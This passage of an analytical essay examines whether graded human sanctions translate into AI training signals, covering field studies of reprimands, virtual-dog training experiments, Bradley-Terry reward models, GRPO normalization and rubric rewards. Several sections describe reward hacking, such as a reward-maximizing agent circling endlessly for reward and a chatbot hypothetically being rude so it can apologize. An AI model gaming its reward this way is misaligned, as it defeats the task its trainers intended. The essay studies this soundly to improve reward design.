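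The diary entries are self-reports, and the study didn't assign anyone to a serious or a trivial offense. Participants were also absent for about a third of the offenses. If people mostly hear about the most serious offenses from others, they have fewer chances to confront the offenders, which could explain part of the pattern. Still, in both the diaries and the train stations, open disapproval did not reliably increase with the seriousness of the offense. The diary participants may have expressed some of their disapproval to third parties instead.

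Countries differ in which kinds of sanction they accept. Eriksson and colleagues found that in countries where people considered gossip more appropriate, they considered physical confrontation (correlation −0.72), avoidance (−0.57) and angry remarks (−0.50) less appropriate. Part of this trade-off is an artifact of adjusting each person's ratings relative to that person's own average, which tends to lower the other ratings when one is high. But people did report more gossip in countries that approved of it more. Gossip was also more acceptable in richer countries. An angry remark presumably signals a graver offense where people would normally complain to a friend than where they would normally speak up, so a model could not judge how severe a sanction it was without knowing something about the speaker's culture.

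### Does grading change what offenders do?

A direct test of whether grading helps would compare people who received graded reactions to their breaches with people who received the same reaction each time. The evidence on informal sanctions is much less direct.

Wiessner found that offenders seldom reformed visibly. In 39% of the 171 cases, the target heard the criticism and showed no response, and she estimates that only a third of those complaints changed anything. Of the 124 cases in which a group did the punishing, 15% led to visible reform or a stated intention to reform. Criticism from a group got an active response more often than criticism from one person, but groups and individuals tended to punish different offenses, so the difference may not mean that stronger sanctions work better. Children were always present when groups criticized someone, so the criticism may have taught them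 the norm even when the offender didn't change.

The laboratory evidence on escalation concerns fines, and some of it counts against raising them for repeat offenses. In one two-stage experiment, participants took fewer risks when the fine fell after a first conviction than when it rose. One possible reason is that a high first fine matters to everyone, while a high second fine matters only to those who expect to offend again. But participants in such an experiment know the rules and penalties, whereas a newcomer who breaks a speech norm may not know it. A first offense is weak evidence of bad intent and a fifth is much stronger, which is a good reason to start gently with someone who is still learning.

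Starting with too gentle a sanction can also backfire. Gneezy and Rustichini, in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten day-care centers and found that parents came late more often after a fine for lateness was introduced. A small penalty can look like a fee for permission. Bicchieri, Dimant and Xiao (2020) describe punishment as weak when it leaves the offender better off than complying would, and note that weak punishment can encourage violations. A frown expresses disapproval in a way that a bill does not, but the colleague in the work chat could similarly conclude that a little teasing is the worst his remarks will ever bring.

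The largest body of data comes from votes on online comments. *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) analyzed about 140 million votes on 42 million comments at four news sites. Votes look like a graded sanction because a comment can receive any share of up-votes from none to all. The researchers asked 66 people how they would feel about various combinations of up-votes and down-votes. The share of up-votes predicted their answers very well, and the total number of votes mattered much less.

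People whose comments are badly received may have been worse writers to begin with, so Cheng and colleagues trained a program to estimate a comment's quality from its words alone. They then paired comments of almost identical estimated quality by people with similar histories, where voters had received one comment well and the other badly. They looked at the next three comments each person wrote. After a bad reception, people wrote worse comments, posted more often and became more likely to vote others down. After a good reception, people didn't improve significantly or write more. Those who received no votes were the most likely to leave.

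This is close to the opposite of what a simple theory of reward and punishment predicts, but the matching was imperfect. The program's estimates agreed only loosely with human judgments of quality, so a badly received comment may have been offensive in a way that the program missed. Its author might also have been getting angrier anyway. Comments counted as badly received if their share of up-votes was in the bottom quarter among comments with at least ten votes. That quarter included comments with up to 73% up-votes at CNN and up to 96% at Breitbart, so some of the "punished" authors had pleased most of their voters. The study compares good receptions with bad ones, so it doesn't test whether graded feedback works better than flat feedback. It does show that a finely graded signal doesn't guarantee improvement, perhaps because authors can't tell from a vote what was wrong.

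### Which form of grading has support?

The evidence is strongest that people vary the kind of sanction in practice, choosing between confrontation, gossip and avoidance partly according to who the offender is and what the offender might do in return. Escalation after repeated offenses is well described among the Ju/'hoansi, but it depends on people remembering one another, which a chatbot and its users often can't do from one conversation to the next. People almost everywhere endorse grading sanctions by the seriousness of the offense, and they do it in the laboratory, but the evidence that their open reactions in daily life follow this pattern is weak. It is still unknown whether any of these three forms of grading improves the offender's behavior more than a uniform reaction would.

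For a developer, the gap between what people endorse and what they do matters more than how rarely they grade their reactions. The passengers in Cologne reprimanded both litterers at the same rate, but others at the same stations could readily say which was worse. If people's judgments are graded and their reactions are not, asking raters how bad a reply is should yield a better scale than watching how users respond to it. This counts against Leibo and colleagues' preference for detecting the sanctions people already give, at least where the aim is to measure seriousness. It doesn't settle whether the grades would survive in a training signal.

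Users may also be franker with a chatbot than with a stranger on a platform, since they have less reason to fear retaliation. If fear keeps people from matching sanctions to the severity of an offense, their reactions to a chatbot could be better graded than their reactions to a person. But the passengers who left the books on the ground had no such fear, and they still made no distinction between a cup and a bag. Similarly, an offended user may close the window whether the reply was clumsy or cruel.

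## Is a sanction a reward or a message?

When the manager sends the colleague a private message about "that's a dumb question", he finds it unpleasant, and he also learns that she thinks he went too far. On one account of sanctions, they work because they are unpleasant, and people learn to avoid whatever brings them on, as they learn not to touch a hot stove. On the other account, a sanction is evidence about what the sanctioner wants, and the person who receives it has to interpret it.

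Both accounts usually predict that the colleague will stop making such remarks where the manager can see them. But if he only wants to avoid unpleasant messages, he can keep insulting people in a chat she doesn't read. If he takes her message as a comment on how to treat colleagues, he has a reason to be kinder there too. Reinforcement learning is built on the first account, since nothing in the procedure requires the model to work out why a reply scored badly.

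### Learning what a scolding is about

*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) begins by distinguishing reward from value. Reward is how good or bad an experience is in itself, while value is an estimate of all the reward that will follow from an action. Opening a jar of honey is not rewarding in itself, but it has value because it leads to the reward of eating the honey. Someone learning alone has to work out values from her own rewards, which can take a long time. A teacher can speed this up because he may already know which actions are worth taking.

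Ho and colleagues argue that people treat praise and scolding as information about value. In one example, a toddler climbs onto a chair, from which he could reach the kitchen counter and a shiny object that his mother knows is a butcher's knife. She scolds him while he is still on the chair. If the scolding is only a punishment, he learns that climbing on the chair is unpleasant when his mother is around. If he asks himself why she scolded him, he can infer that the counter and the shiny object are off limits too, although she mentioned neither. He has no reason to become wary of the refrigerator, which was equally close, because it wasn't part of his plan.

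The message account can also explain why people keep following a lesson after the teacher stops enforcing it. Suppose a mentor praises a student for writing short, clear sentences, and the student keeps writing them after graduating, when the mentor no longer reads his work. If he wrote that way only for the praise, he should gradually stop. But if he learned from the praise that such sentences are good, he has no reason to think they became worse when the praise ended.

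This argument is about how learning from other people ought to work, and it includes no new experiment on learners. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have rarely tested these abilities with praise and punishment. Most of their evidence comes from imitation. For example, 18-month-olds who watched an adult try and fail to do something then did what the adult had intended, though they had never seen it done. That shows that small children can infer the purpose of an action, but not that they also infer the purpose of a scolding.

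### A reward maximizer that never finishes

The two accounts differ most clearly when a task takes several steps. Suppose a virtual dog is on a path beside the door of a house, and its trainer wants it to go in and keep off the grass. She gives it +2 for going in, −1 for stepping onto the grass and +2 for stepping back onto the path. Each score is reasonable as a comment on what the dog has just done.

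Now suppose that the dog is a program that maximizes its total reward. It counts a reward that comes one step later at 0.9 of its full worth, a reward two steps later at 0.81, and so on. The 0.9 is called the discount factor. Going in earns 2 and ends the exercise. Stepping onto the grass and back earns −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8, and the dog is then beside the door again, free to repeat the trick. Doing this forever is worth

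0.8 + 0.81 × 0.8 + 0.81² × 0.8 + … = 0.8 / (1 − 0.81) = 0.8 / 0.19 ≈ 4.21.

Since 4.21 is more than 2, the dog never goes in. Even a dog that had to stop eventually would take a detour first, because one detour followed by going in is worth 0.8 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.42. Computer scientists call such a loop a positive reward cycle.

A second program uses the same feedback to infer what the trainer wants. At the door, it starts with even odds that she wants it to go in or to step onto the grass. It assumes that she rewards right moves and punishes wrong ones nine times out of ten. The reward for going in then favors the first possibility by 9 to 1, and the punishment for stepping onto the grass favors it by another 9 to 1, making the odds 81 to 1. The reward for stepping back is evidence about what to do on the grass, not at the door, so this dog goes in.

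In general, the first program chooses the action a with the highest value in its current position s, where

Q(s, a) = f + γ × max Q(s′, a′).

Here f is the trainer's feedback, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next position, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The second program computes how probable each complete plan is, given all the feedback so far:

P(plan | feedback) ∝ P(plan) × P(feedback | plan).

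It then takes the action that the probable plans favor. Feedback is a quantity to collect in the first formula and evidence in the second.

The trainer could correct her incentives. If the penalty for stepping onto the grass were 2 instead of 1, the first dog would lose 0.2 on each loop and would go in. It would also go in if it gave less weight to the future, since with a discount factor of 0.8 the endless loop is worth only about 1.67. The problem arises because the trainer is giving comments to a far-sighted program that adds them up.

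The same thing could happen with speech. Suppose a chatbot loses 1 point for a rude remark and gains 2 for a graceful apology. Both scores match how most people feel about rudeness and apologies. But a chatbot that maximized its total score would have a reason to be rude so that it could apologize.

### How people train a virtual dog

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested which kind of learner people have in mind when they give feedback. Thirty-nine people recruited online saw 24 separate moves, each by a different dog, on a grid of nine squares. A path ran up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, and the other four squares were garden. Participants responded to each move on a scale from a mild electric shock through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats, which the researchers coded from −1 to +1.

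One six-step loop takes the dog up the path, down through the garden and back to the start. Participants' feedback for the loop added up to +1.20 on average, so a reward maximizer would have good reason to keep repeating it. Only one participant gave a pattern of feedback suited to a reward maximizer.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, analyzed the same data in more detail and added new experiments, so the two papers are not independent evidence. They checked whether participants had misjudged what a dog would enjoy. Thirty-five of the 39 thought a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing. Taking such judgments into account, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a dog would want to repeat.

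The researchers also tested whether people use words as comments but biscuits as incentives. They gave 40 new participants a scale with only shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, and another 40 a scale with only scolding and praise. Thirty-six people in the first group and 35 in the second created loops, so people apparently used even biscuits and shocks as comments.

The exact meaning of the comments is less clear. In the first experiment, 15 people mostly rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the researchers had expected. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. They seem to have been commenting on the dog's position rather than its progress. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people don't design incentives than for any one theory of how to interpret their feedback.

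A trainer who saw her dog running in circles might change her approach. In three further studies, each with 180 participants, people trained a program that learned from them over ten rounds. Four of the six programs maximized reward and two inferred the trainer's plan. By the end, all six had largely learned to stay on the path, but only the two that inferred the plan reached the house consistently. People did not reduce the rewards they gave to dogs that exploited them. Programs better at maximizing reward tended to be harder to train. The results were similar when the learner on the screen was a four-year-old boy and people could only praise or scold him.

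A reward maximizer could learn the task. A simulated trainer that punished wrong moves and rewarded only arrival at the house eventually taught all six programs, including the two that inferred plans. But people did not find this approach, even when offered a bonus that supposedly depended on how well the dog performed afterwards.

People did become less generous with their feedback once the dog was performing well. In a study with 41 people, the dog followed a script in which it improved and then performed perfectly for seven days. When it then walked the six-step loop, people's feedback no longer added up to significantly more than zero. They still rewarded correct steps on the way, by about 0.43 on average. They may have given less because a dog that knows the way needs less encouragement.

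The studies all used a grid of nine squares, and the participants knew that the dogs and the boy were not real. The studies also show only how people teach. Ho and colleagues note that researchers still need to test whether human learners take such feedback as communication.

### Programs that interpret feedback

Computer scientists had already built machines that interpret human feedback as a signal. Ho and colleagues cite work by Griffith and others in 2013 and by Loftin and others in 2014, and report that people found these machines easier to teach. Loftin's group also found that people differ in how they use reward and punishment to train a machine.

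Such a program needs a model of how likely its teacher is to reward a right action and to punish a wrong one. The simplest version assumes that she knows which action is right, that she responds to the latest action, and that the same action always deserves the same response. Ordinary conversation violates all three assumptions. A user may be wrong about the facts, may lose patience over something the chatbot did five messages earlier, or may praise a step less once the chatbot has mastered it. A program that assumed constant feedback could treat the fading praise as evidence that the step was becoming less correct.

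Silence is even harder to interpret, because it can accompany either approval or disapproval. People say nothing when nothing is wrong, but the 57-country survey by Eriksson and colleagues suggested that they also let many minor breaches pass.

The program also needs a set of possible plans to choose from. The grid allowed 2,592 plans, few enough for a computer to consider them all. Participants were quicker to teach a program that began with all 2,592 equally likely than one that began with a narrower set of 398. The narrower set biased the second program toward treating the path squares as desirable in themselves, when only the house was. In conversation, nobody can list all the rules that a raised eyebrow might express. A language model has some advantage because its training text contains many people explaining why they are offended, but it can still fail to consider the right rule.

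A cruder remedy is to keep maximizing reward but make the program short-sighted. With a discount factor of zero, the dog at the door compares only the immediate rewards, 2 and −1, and goes in. Ho and colleagues cite Knox and Stone's research on this approach and point out that it prevents useful generalization to future actions. A chatbot that optimized only for the user's next reaction would never ask a mildly annoying question to give a better answer later.

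### What people take from a punishment

Research on punishment gives some idea of how its recipients see it. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments. People expected a harmless punishment that communicated disapproval to be as effective as a harmful one, and in some situations they preferred it. They readily looked for the message in a punishment and expected someone to learn more from it when the message was easier to infer.

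This is hard to explain if punishment works only by harming the offender, since a harmless punishment would then have little effect. But people may be wrong about which punishments work. In train stations in Cologne, passengers' views about the right reprimand did not match what other passengers did. Sarin and colleagues' findings are better evidence about how people understand punishment than about how much it changes an offender.

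Words and punishment also seem to be partly interchangeable. *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* reports two experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by letting the other down, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Players punished less when they could tell the other player how they felt. If they had punished only to make selfishness less rewarding, being able to complain should not have changed how much they punished.

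Ho and colleagues describe research by Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others in which learners took praise as a good sign when they thought the teacher didn't know their ability. When they thought the teacher did know it, they took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one. A student whose teacher congratulates her on an easy sum, for example, may reasonably conclude that the teacher expected her to fail. A fixed score for praise would be wrong in one of these two cases.

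What people learn from a punishment also depends on what they believe about the person who imposes it. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, asked 358 people to read about imaginary societies in which an authority catches someone performing an unfamiliar act, such as "daxing", and can punish it harshly, mildly or not at all. When participants knew the authority cared about justice, punishment made them think the act considerably more wrong, especially when it was harsh. When they had read that the authority cared little about justice, punishment changed their view of the act much less. If they already believed the act was harmless, punishment lowered their opinion of the authority, whom they judged to be biased against the person punished.

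The participants observed fictional events, so the study doesn't show how someone reacts to being punished. But it does support graded sanctions in one respect, because people who trust the person responding can infer from a harsher response that a breach is more serious.

There is also some behavioral evidence. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) found that when third parties were paid to punish, the people they punished went on to contribute less to others. Alam and Rai argue that the payment undermines the message, since the punisher may just want the money. A learner who cared only about the penalty would not mind who profits from it. However, if paid punishers also punish people who have done nothing wrong, contributing offers less protection from punishment, so a learner who cared only about the penalty could also contribute less.

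The day-care centers are also hard to explain on the cost account, because a fine should have made lateness less common, but lateness increased. Costs are still relevant. When the Ju/'hoansi refused to share meat with a man who showed off, they let him know what they thought of him, but he also went without meat.

### Defining a sanction without reward

Leibo and colleagues go further in their 2026 theory and define a sanction without mentioning reward at all. They describe sanctions as words or actions that convey approval or disapproval, and then define them by their effect on what a person is likely to do. Let c be the context, a′ the insult and a a polite answer. A piece of socially caused information s is a sanction if

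p(a′ | c) > p(a | c), but p(a′ | c, s) < p(a | c, s).

For example, the colleague might be 60% likely to type the insult and 40% likely to answer politely. After he reads a teammate's complaint about someone else's rudeness, the chances might change to 20% and 80%. The complaint has reversed which action is more likely, so it counts as a sanction, even though nobody has punished him.

Taken literally, this definition is too strict. A frown that reduced the chance of the insult from 90% to 60% would not qualify, because the insult would still be the likelier action. That would exclude many of the mild reactions that make sanctions graded. The theory's definition of sensitivity to sanctions fits better, because it requires only that the sanctioned action become less likely. The phrase about approval and disapproval is also essential. Without it, a teammate's remark that someone has already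 found the figures could wrongly count as a sanction, because it may change what the colleague types.

Leibo and colleagues say that people learn by convention which reactions express disapproval. That is plausible for offensive hand gestures, but less so for an electric shock. Ho and colleagues point out that if rewards and punishments were arbitrary signs, a society could just as easily use punishment to mean "correct", which seems unlikely. People understand a punishment to mean "wrong" partly because it hurts, so on this point the cost account and the message account depend on each other.

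The definition also applies to bystanders, such as the friend who hears the complaint about the prime minister. Leibo and colleagues consider learning from other people's sanctions a challenge for standard models of reinforcement learning. But a bystander who cares only about penalties can also learn from what happens to others. If she sees a colleague lose a project after an insult, she has a selfish reason to avoid insulting people. To tell the accounts apart, researchers would have to check whether she also changes her behavior where nobody could sanction her.

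Supporters of rational choice, the view that people act to get as much as possible of what they want, can also agree that a sanction is a message. *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* presents a model in which people decide whether to punish by weighing the direct consequences and what observers will conclude about their values and motives. The person sending the message is therefore still maximizing something. Similarly, the observers in Radkani and colleagues' model assume that an authority weighs its own interests, the harm to the target and the demands of justice.

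Leibo and colleagues accept that rational-choice theories may explain many of the same phenomena, but prefer their own theory because it is simpler. It uses one mechanism, completing familiar patterns, and does not require the researcher to specify in advance what people want. This argument is not very convincing, since their theory assumes a network that has already absorbed a culture. That is a large assumption, even if nobody has to write it down as a list of preferences. Both kinds of theory allow sanctions to serve as messages, so evidence that people treat them as messages cannot settle the dispute.

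### Designing a reward

The evidence counts against the simplest version of the template's claim about reward, in which a developer scores each human reaction and trains a model to maximize the total. People evidently mean their reactions as comments much of the time, and expect the other person to work out what those comments are about.

Training on preference comparisons differs slightly from that simple version, because the reward model uses the raters' choices as evidence of how good other replies would be. That is a form of interpretation, but the algorithm then maximizes the resulting score. If the reward model scores politeness as if it were helpfulness, the language model will learn to be polite at the expense of being helpful.

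The danger of loops depends on what the developer scores. If a model writes one reply and receives one score, it has nothing to repeat. Ho and colleagues note that the two accounts make the same predictions when the learner only has to choose one of several actions. Loops become possible when a model collects reward at each step of a long conversation or task. Leibo and colleagues (2024) proposed basing a reward on users' own reactions, such as the emotional tone of their messages. A developer who added up these reactions turn by turn would be in the same position as the people training the dogs. For example, if a user thanked the model for correcting its mistake, the thanks would also reward the model for having made the mistake.

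One precaution is to make the penalty for a breach at least as large as the reward for repairing it. The chatbot that loses 1 point for rudeness and gains 2 for apologizing would gain nothing from the cycle if it lost 2 for rudeness. But someone has to notice the loop first, and the participants who watched their dogs run in circles did not fix it. Another precaution is to score only the finished conversation. This removes the reward for intermediate steps but gives a much less informative signal, because a low score for forty messages doesn't show which of them was rude.

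Developers can also preserve more of the message. When a forum moderator removes a post without explanation, its author has to guess what was wrong with it. A note naming the rule makes the right lesson much easier to find without adding to the punishment. This fits what people told Sarin and colleagues about when punishment teaches. It may also help explain why commenters in the study by Cheng and colleagues did not improve after negative votes, which came without reasons. For a language model, the equivalent would be to keep the user's objection together with the reply and the setting, and perhaps to train on written critiques as well as scores.

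The model, or a second model, could then propose the rule behind the objection and apply it to new cases. The proposed rule needs checking because an objection, unlike a score, has to be interpreted, and the model may infer the wrong rule. If a user objects to a blunt answer about a relative's death, a model might infer that it should be gentler with the bereaved, or that it should avoid blunt answers altogether. Both rules explain the objection equally well. A developer can find out which one the model inferred by asking it a dry question about tax law and seeing whether it still answers bluntly.

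## How much of a graded sanction survives in a training signal?

A manager asks a chatbot for a note congratulating a colleague on her promotion. One draft misspells "congratulations". Another is spelled correctly but says the director has always had a soft spot for her, which insinuates that she didn't earn the promotion. Most people would find the insinuation much worse. If a human assistant had written the drafts, the manager might correct the spelling without comment but have a serious talk with the assistant about the insinuation.

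The template implies that a model can learn from differences in how strongly people react. It can do so only if those differences affect how the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights. The most common methods lose much of this information, either when a rater's opinion is reduced to a choice between two replies or when the algorithm converts rewards into weight adjustments.

### From opinion to reward

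A rater who compares a draft containing a misspelling with a clean one, and then a draft containing an insinuation with a clean one, will probably pick the clean draft both times. She may be only amused by the misspelling but appalled by the insinuation, yet both choices will appear in the data as identical wins for the clean draft.

Developers then fit a reward model to many such choices. They usually use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents as the standard approach:

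P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two replies, and σ turns the gap between them into a probability. With no gap, judges should choose A half the time. A gap of 1 corresponds to 73% and a gap of 3 to 95%. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If a share p of judges choose A, the best fit has σ(r_A − r_B) = p, which gives

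r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If 99% of judges mark down the misspelled draft, its reward is ln 99, or about 4.6, below that of the clean draft. If only 70% notice the insinuation, and the other 30% prefer that draft because it sounds warmer, the gap is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. The misspelling lowers the reward more than five times as much as the insinuation does, because the gap measures how widely judges agree rather than how bad they think the fault is.

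*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives a similar example. Nearly everyone would choose a reply without an obvious spelling error over the same reply with one, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice, so the formula gives the two improvements equal weight.

Agreement among raters carries some information about severity. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) notes that labeling errors are more common when raters only slightly prefer one reply, so strong preferences probably produce more consistent choices. But agreement doesn't track severity when a fault is obvious but trivial, or serious but easy to miss. Many breaches of speech norms, such as innuendo and condescension, are easy to miss.

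Collecting more choices would not solve this. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that choices measure the gap in reward only relative to the noise in people's judgments. If the gap and the noise both doubled, people would choose exactly as before. A fitted gap of 0.85 could therefore mean a small difference that judges see clearly or a large one that they see poorly. In practice, developers often have just one comparison per prompt, so the data don't show the 70%, and the reward model has to estimate it from similar cases.

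### From reward to adjustment

Even a reward model that got severity right might not help. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, the language model writes several replies to the same prompt and each one receives a reward. The algorithm then calculates an "advantage" for each reply:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

A positive advantage makes the reply more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change. The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group are spread, so dividing by it puts every group on the same scale, but it also removes most of the information about severity. The table shows groups of four replies in which three are equally good and one is worse.

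| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of the worst reply | The same without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0.99 | 0.9975 | 0.0043 | −1.73 | −0.0075 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | −1.73 | −0.75 |
| 1, 1, 1, −10 | −1.75 | 4.76 | −1.73 | −8.25 |

The worst reply gets −√3, or about −1.73, whether it is slightly or catastrophically worse. (Some software calculates the standard deviation a little differently and gives −1.5 in every row instead.) *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of only two replies, dividing by the standard deviation preserves only which reply scored higher.

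Some grading survives when faults of different severity appear in the same group. With rewards of 1, 1, 0 and −10, the advantages are 0.65, 0.65, 0.43 and −1.73. The worst reply gets a much lower advantage than the others, but the reply with the smaller fault gets a positive one because it is better than the group's average. If the misspelled draft appeared in the same group as the insinuating one, training would make the misspelling slightly more likely.

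When every reply in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group, even if every reply is cruel. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be uniform in this way on a set of 215,608 mathematics problems marked right or wrong. Rare faults in speech pose a related problem. If a model slips an insinuation into 1% of its drafts, only about 8% of groups of eight will contain one, and there is nothing to penalize in the rest.

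Several variants change how the algorithm uses the standard deviation. DAPO generates more groups than it needs and discards those with a standard deviation of zero. Every remaining group contributes to training, but this doesn't restore severity. Dr. GRPO, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, as in the last column of the table. They objected that the division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

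Researchers disagree about whether to skip this division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that skipping it improved the quality and variety of replies when the rewards came from a Bradley-Terry-style model. Such rewards are noisy, and the division magnifies the noise when they are close together. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division as a way to adapt the size of each training step. In an experiment on using software tools, Liu, Dong and colleagues (*GDPO*, 2026) found that a model trained without the division gave equally correct answers but failed to learn the required format.

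Skipping the division helps with severity only if the rewards were already on the right scale. In a group of three clean drafts and one faulty one, scored by the Bradley-Terry model above, the faulty draft gets −1.73 with the division, whether its fault is the misspelling or the insinuation. Without the division, it gets −3.4 for the misspelling and −0.64 for the insinuation. A developer who changed the algorithm but not the reward would push about five times as hard against the misspelling as against the insinuation.

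### Asking raters how much better a reply is

Some datasets record how strongly raters preferred the winning reply, as "slightly better", "better" or "significantly better", and developers have used these ratings in different ways. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta's Llama 2 project subtracted a margin from the gap between the two replies' scores in the loss formula, so the reward model had to score the replies further apart when the preference was strong. *HelpSteer2-Preference* examines a method that instead multiplies the penalty for a wrong prediction, by 3 for the strongest preferences and by 1 for the weakest.

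Even after multiplying by the weights, a serious fault can have a smaller gap than a slight one. Suppose the 70% of judges who notice the insinuation call the clean draft significantly better, with a weight of 3, and the other 30% call the warm-sounding draft slightly better, with a weight of 1. The weighted odds are 2.1 to 0.3, or 7 to 1, so the fitted gap rises from 0.85 to ln 7, or about 1.9. The misspelling, which all the judges consider slight, still has a gap of 4.6. The weights also help determine which comparisons the reward model gets right when it can't fit them all.

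Afsharrad and colleagues object that such numbers are arbitrary, since nobody has shown that a strong preference should count three times as much as a weak one. They instead treat the ratings as steps on a scale and learn from the training data where one step ends and the next begins. A gap just above zero might mean "slightly better", for example, and a gap beyond some learned threshold "significantly better". On new comparisons, their reward models predicted the strength of a preference to within one step about 85% of the time. But the thresholds are the same for everyone, so the method treats a rater who saves "significantly better" for real harm the same as one who uses it freely.

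Whitfill and Slocum argue that comparisons alone cannot settle which improvements matter most. Their proof uses two models that differ on only two prompts, with each model giving the better reply to one of them. Two developers who agree about which replies are better, but disagree about which prompt is more important, would record identical comparisons. Any training method based on those comparisons would therefore pick the same model for both developers, and one of them would get the wrong model.

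The proof shows that no method based on comparisons can always choose well, not that comparisons usually lead to bad choices. But such trade-offs do occur. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 test comparisons during an ordinary training run, and the model got worse on 27% of them even though it improved overall.

Their remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay to replace one reply with the other, and to fit the reward gap to that amount. This changes the result for the promotion note. Suppose the judges who notice the insinuation would pay $10 to get rid of it, and the others would pay 50 cents to keep the warmer draft. The average is 0.7 × $10 − 0.3 × $0.50, or $6.85. If the judges would pay only 20 cents to correct the misspelling, the insinuation counts for more even though fewer people noticed it, because the method averages amounts instead of counting votes.

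Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 such judgments from five labelers. They compared training on the amounts with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. One test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeler to say which model she preferred overall. Training on the amounts favored the model she chose in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO.

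The gains were less clear in full training runs. On new pairs of replies, training on amounts and DPO both favored the reply people preferred only about 51 to 52% of the time, barely better than chance. When each pair counted in proportion to the amount people would pay, the figures were 57% for training on amounts and 53% for DPO. On purely stylistic differences, training on amounts did worse, at 56% against 67% for DPO. A developer who cared more about serious faults than about polish would want roughly this trade-off.

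Labelers said that each judgment took only 6 to 10% longer. A bigger worry is that no money changed hands, and the argument assumes that $5 is worth exactly five times as much to a labeler as $1. Whitfill and Slocum suggest rescaling each labeler's amounts so that generous labelers don't dominate, but this would also remove a real difference between someone who takes insults seriously and someone who doesn't.

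Khorasani and colleagues combine rated strength with an estimate of how uncertain people's judgments are for each prompt. Skywork, a separate model, scored their best version's replies above DPO's 65 to 68% of the time. That version also corrected for reply length, so the improvement can't be attributed to strength ratings alone. The method also takes a lot of computation, because estimating the uncertainty requires training five auxiliary models before the final one.

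### Scoring the parts of a reply

A strength rating still doesn't show where the fault is. If the insinuation is one sentence in an otherwise kind note, a low score for the whole note discourages the kind sentences as well. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), an early case for feedback on parts of a reply, argued that a single reward gives too little guidance on a long text, and that people struggle to compare two texts that each contain several kinds of fault. Marking a passage and naming the problem gives the model more to learn from.

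*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version in which a reward model scores each segment and the scores are added up. The textbook notes that human preferences about segments are hard to collect. Another drawback is that an algorithm that used only the total would let the model make up for an insult with compliments, which few recipients would accept. If each friendly sentence earns 1 point and the insinuation loses 2, a note with three friendly sentences and the insinuation still has a total of 1.

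### Scoring by rubric

A rubric splits the judgment by criterion instead of by passage. In 2025 several groups began using rubrics written for individual prompts as training rewards, in areas such as medicine where a computer can't simply check the answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Each criterion has a weight, positive for something desirable and negative for something undesirable. A second language model, the verifier, decides whether each criterion holds. The reward is the weight of the good criteria met and the bad ones avoided, divided by the total weight.

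For the promotion note, a developer might give 2 points for naming the new job, 2 for warmth, 1 for correct spelling and −5 for a demeaning insinuation. The weights add up to 10 in absolute value. A clean draft scores 1, a misspelled one 0.9 and an insinuating one 0.5. The developer has written severity into the reward, so severity no longer depends on how many judges agree. But someone has to think of insinuations in advance, and the verifier has to notice them.

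Mahmoud and colleagues trained their models with standard GRPO, which would undo much of this grading. In a group with three clean drafts, the fourth draft gets an advantage of −1.73 whether its reward is 0.9 or 0.5. GDPO, the method of Liu, Dong and colleagues, avoids this by normalizing each reward separately and then applying the weights. If only one draft in four has a spelling mistake, which has a weight of 1, its advantage on that criterion is −1.73. If only one contains the insinuation, which has a weight of 5, its advantage on that criterion is about −8.7. A final step rescales the whole batch together, which preserves the ratio between the two.

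Liu, Dong and colleagues tested GDPO on tool use, mathematics and programming, and it did better than GRPO on all three. But when one goal was much easier than another, models tended to optimize for the easy one even if it had the lower weight. Giving no reward for the easy goal until the model had met the hard one worked better. Adding "warmest congratulations" might similarly be easier for a chatbot than avoiding condescension, so a developer could withhold the points for warmth from any condescending draft.

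### Training on written criticism

Instead of giving a score, the manager could write: "Take out the line about the director. It suggests she didn't earn this." People often use sanctions to communicate objections like this, and a language model can read them. A model that sees the criticism can usually improve its next draft. It is harder to make the lesson last so that a later user gets a good first draft.

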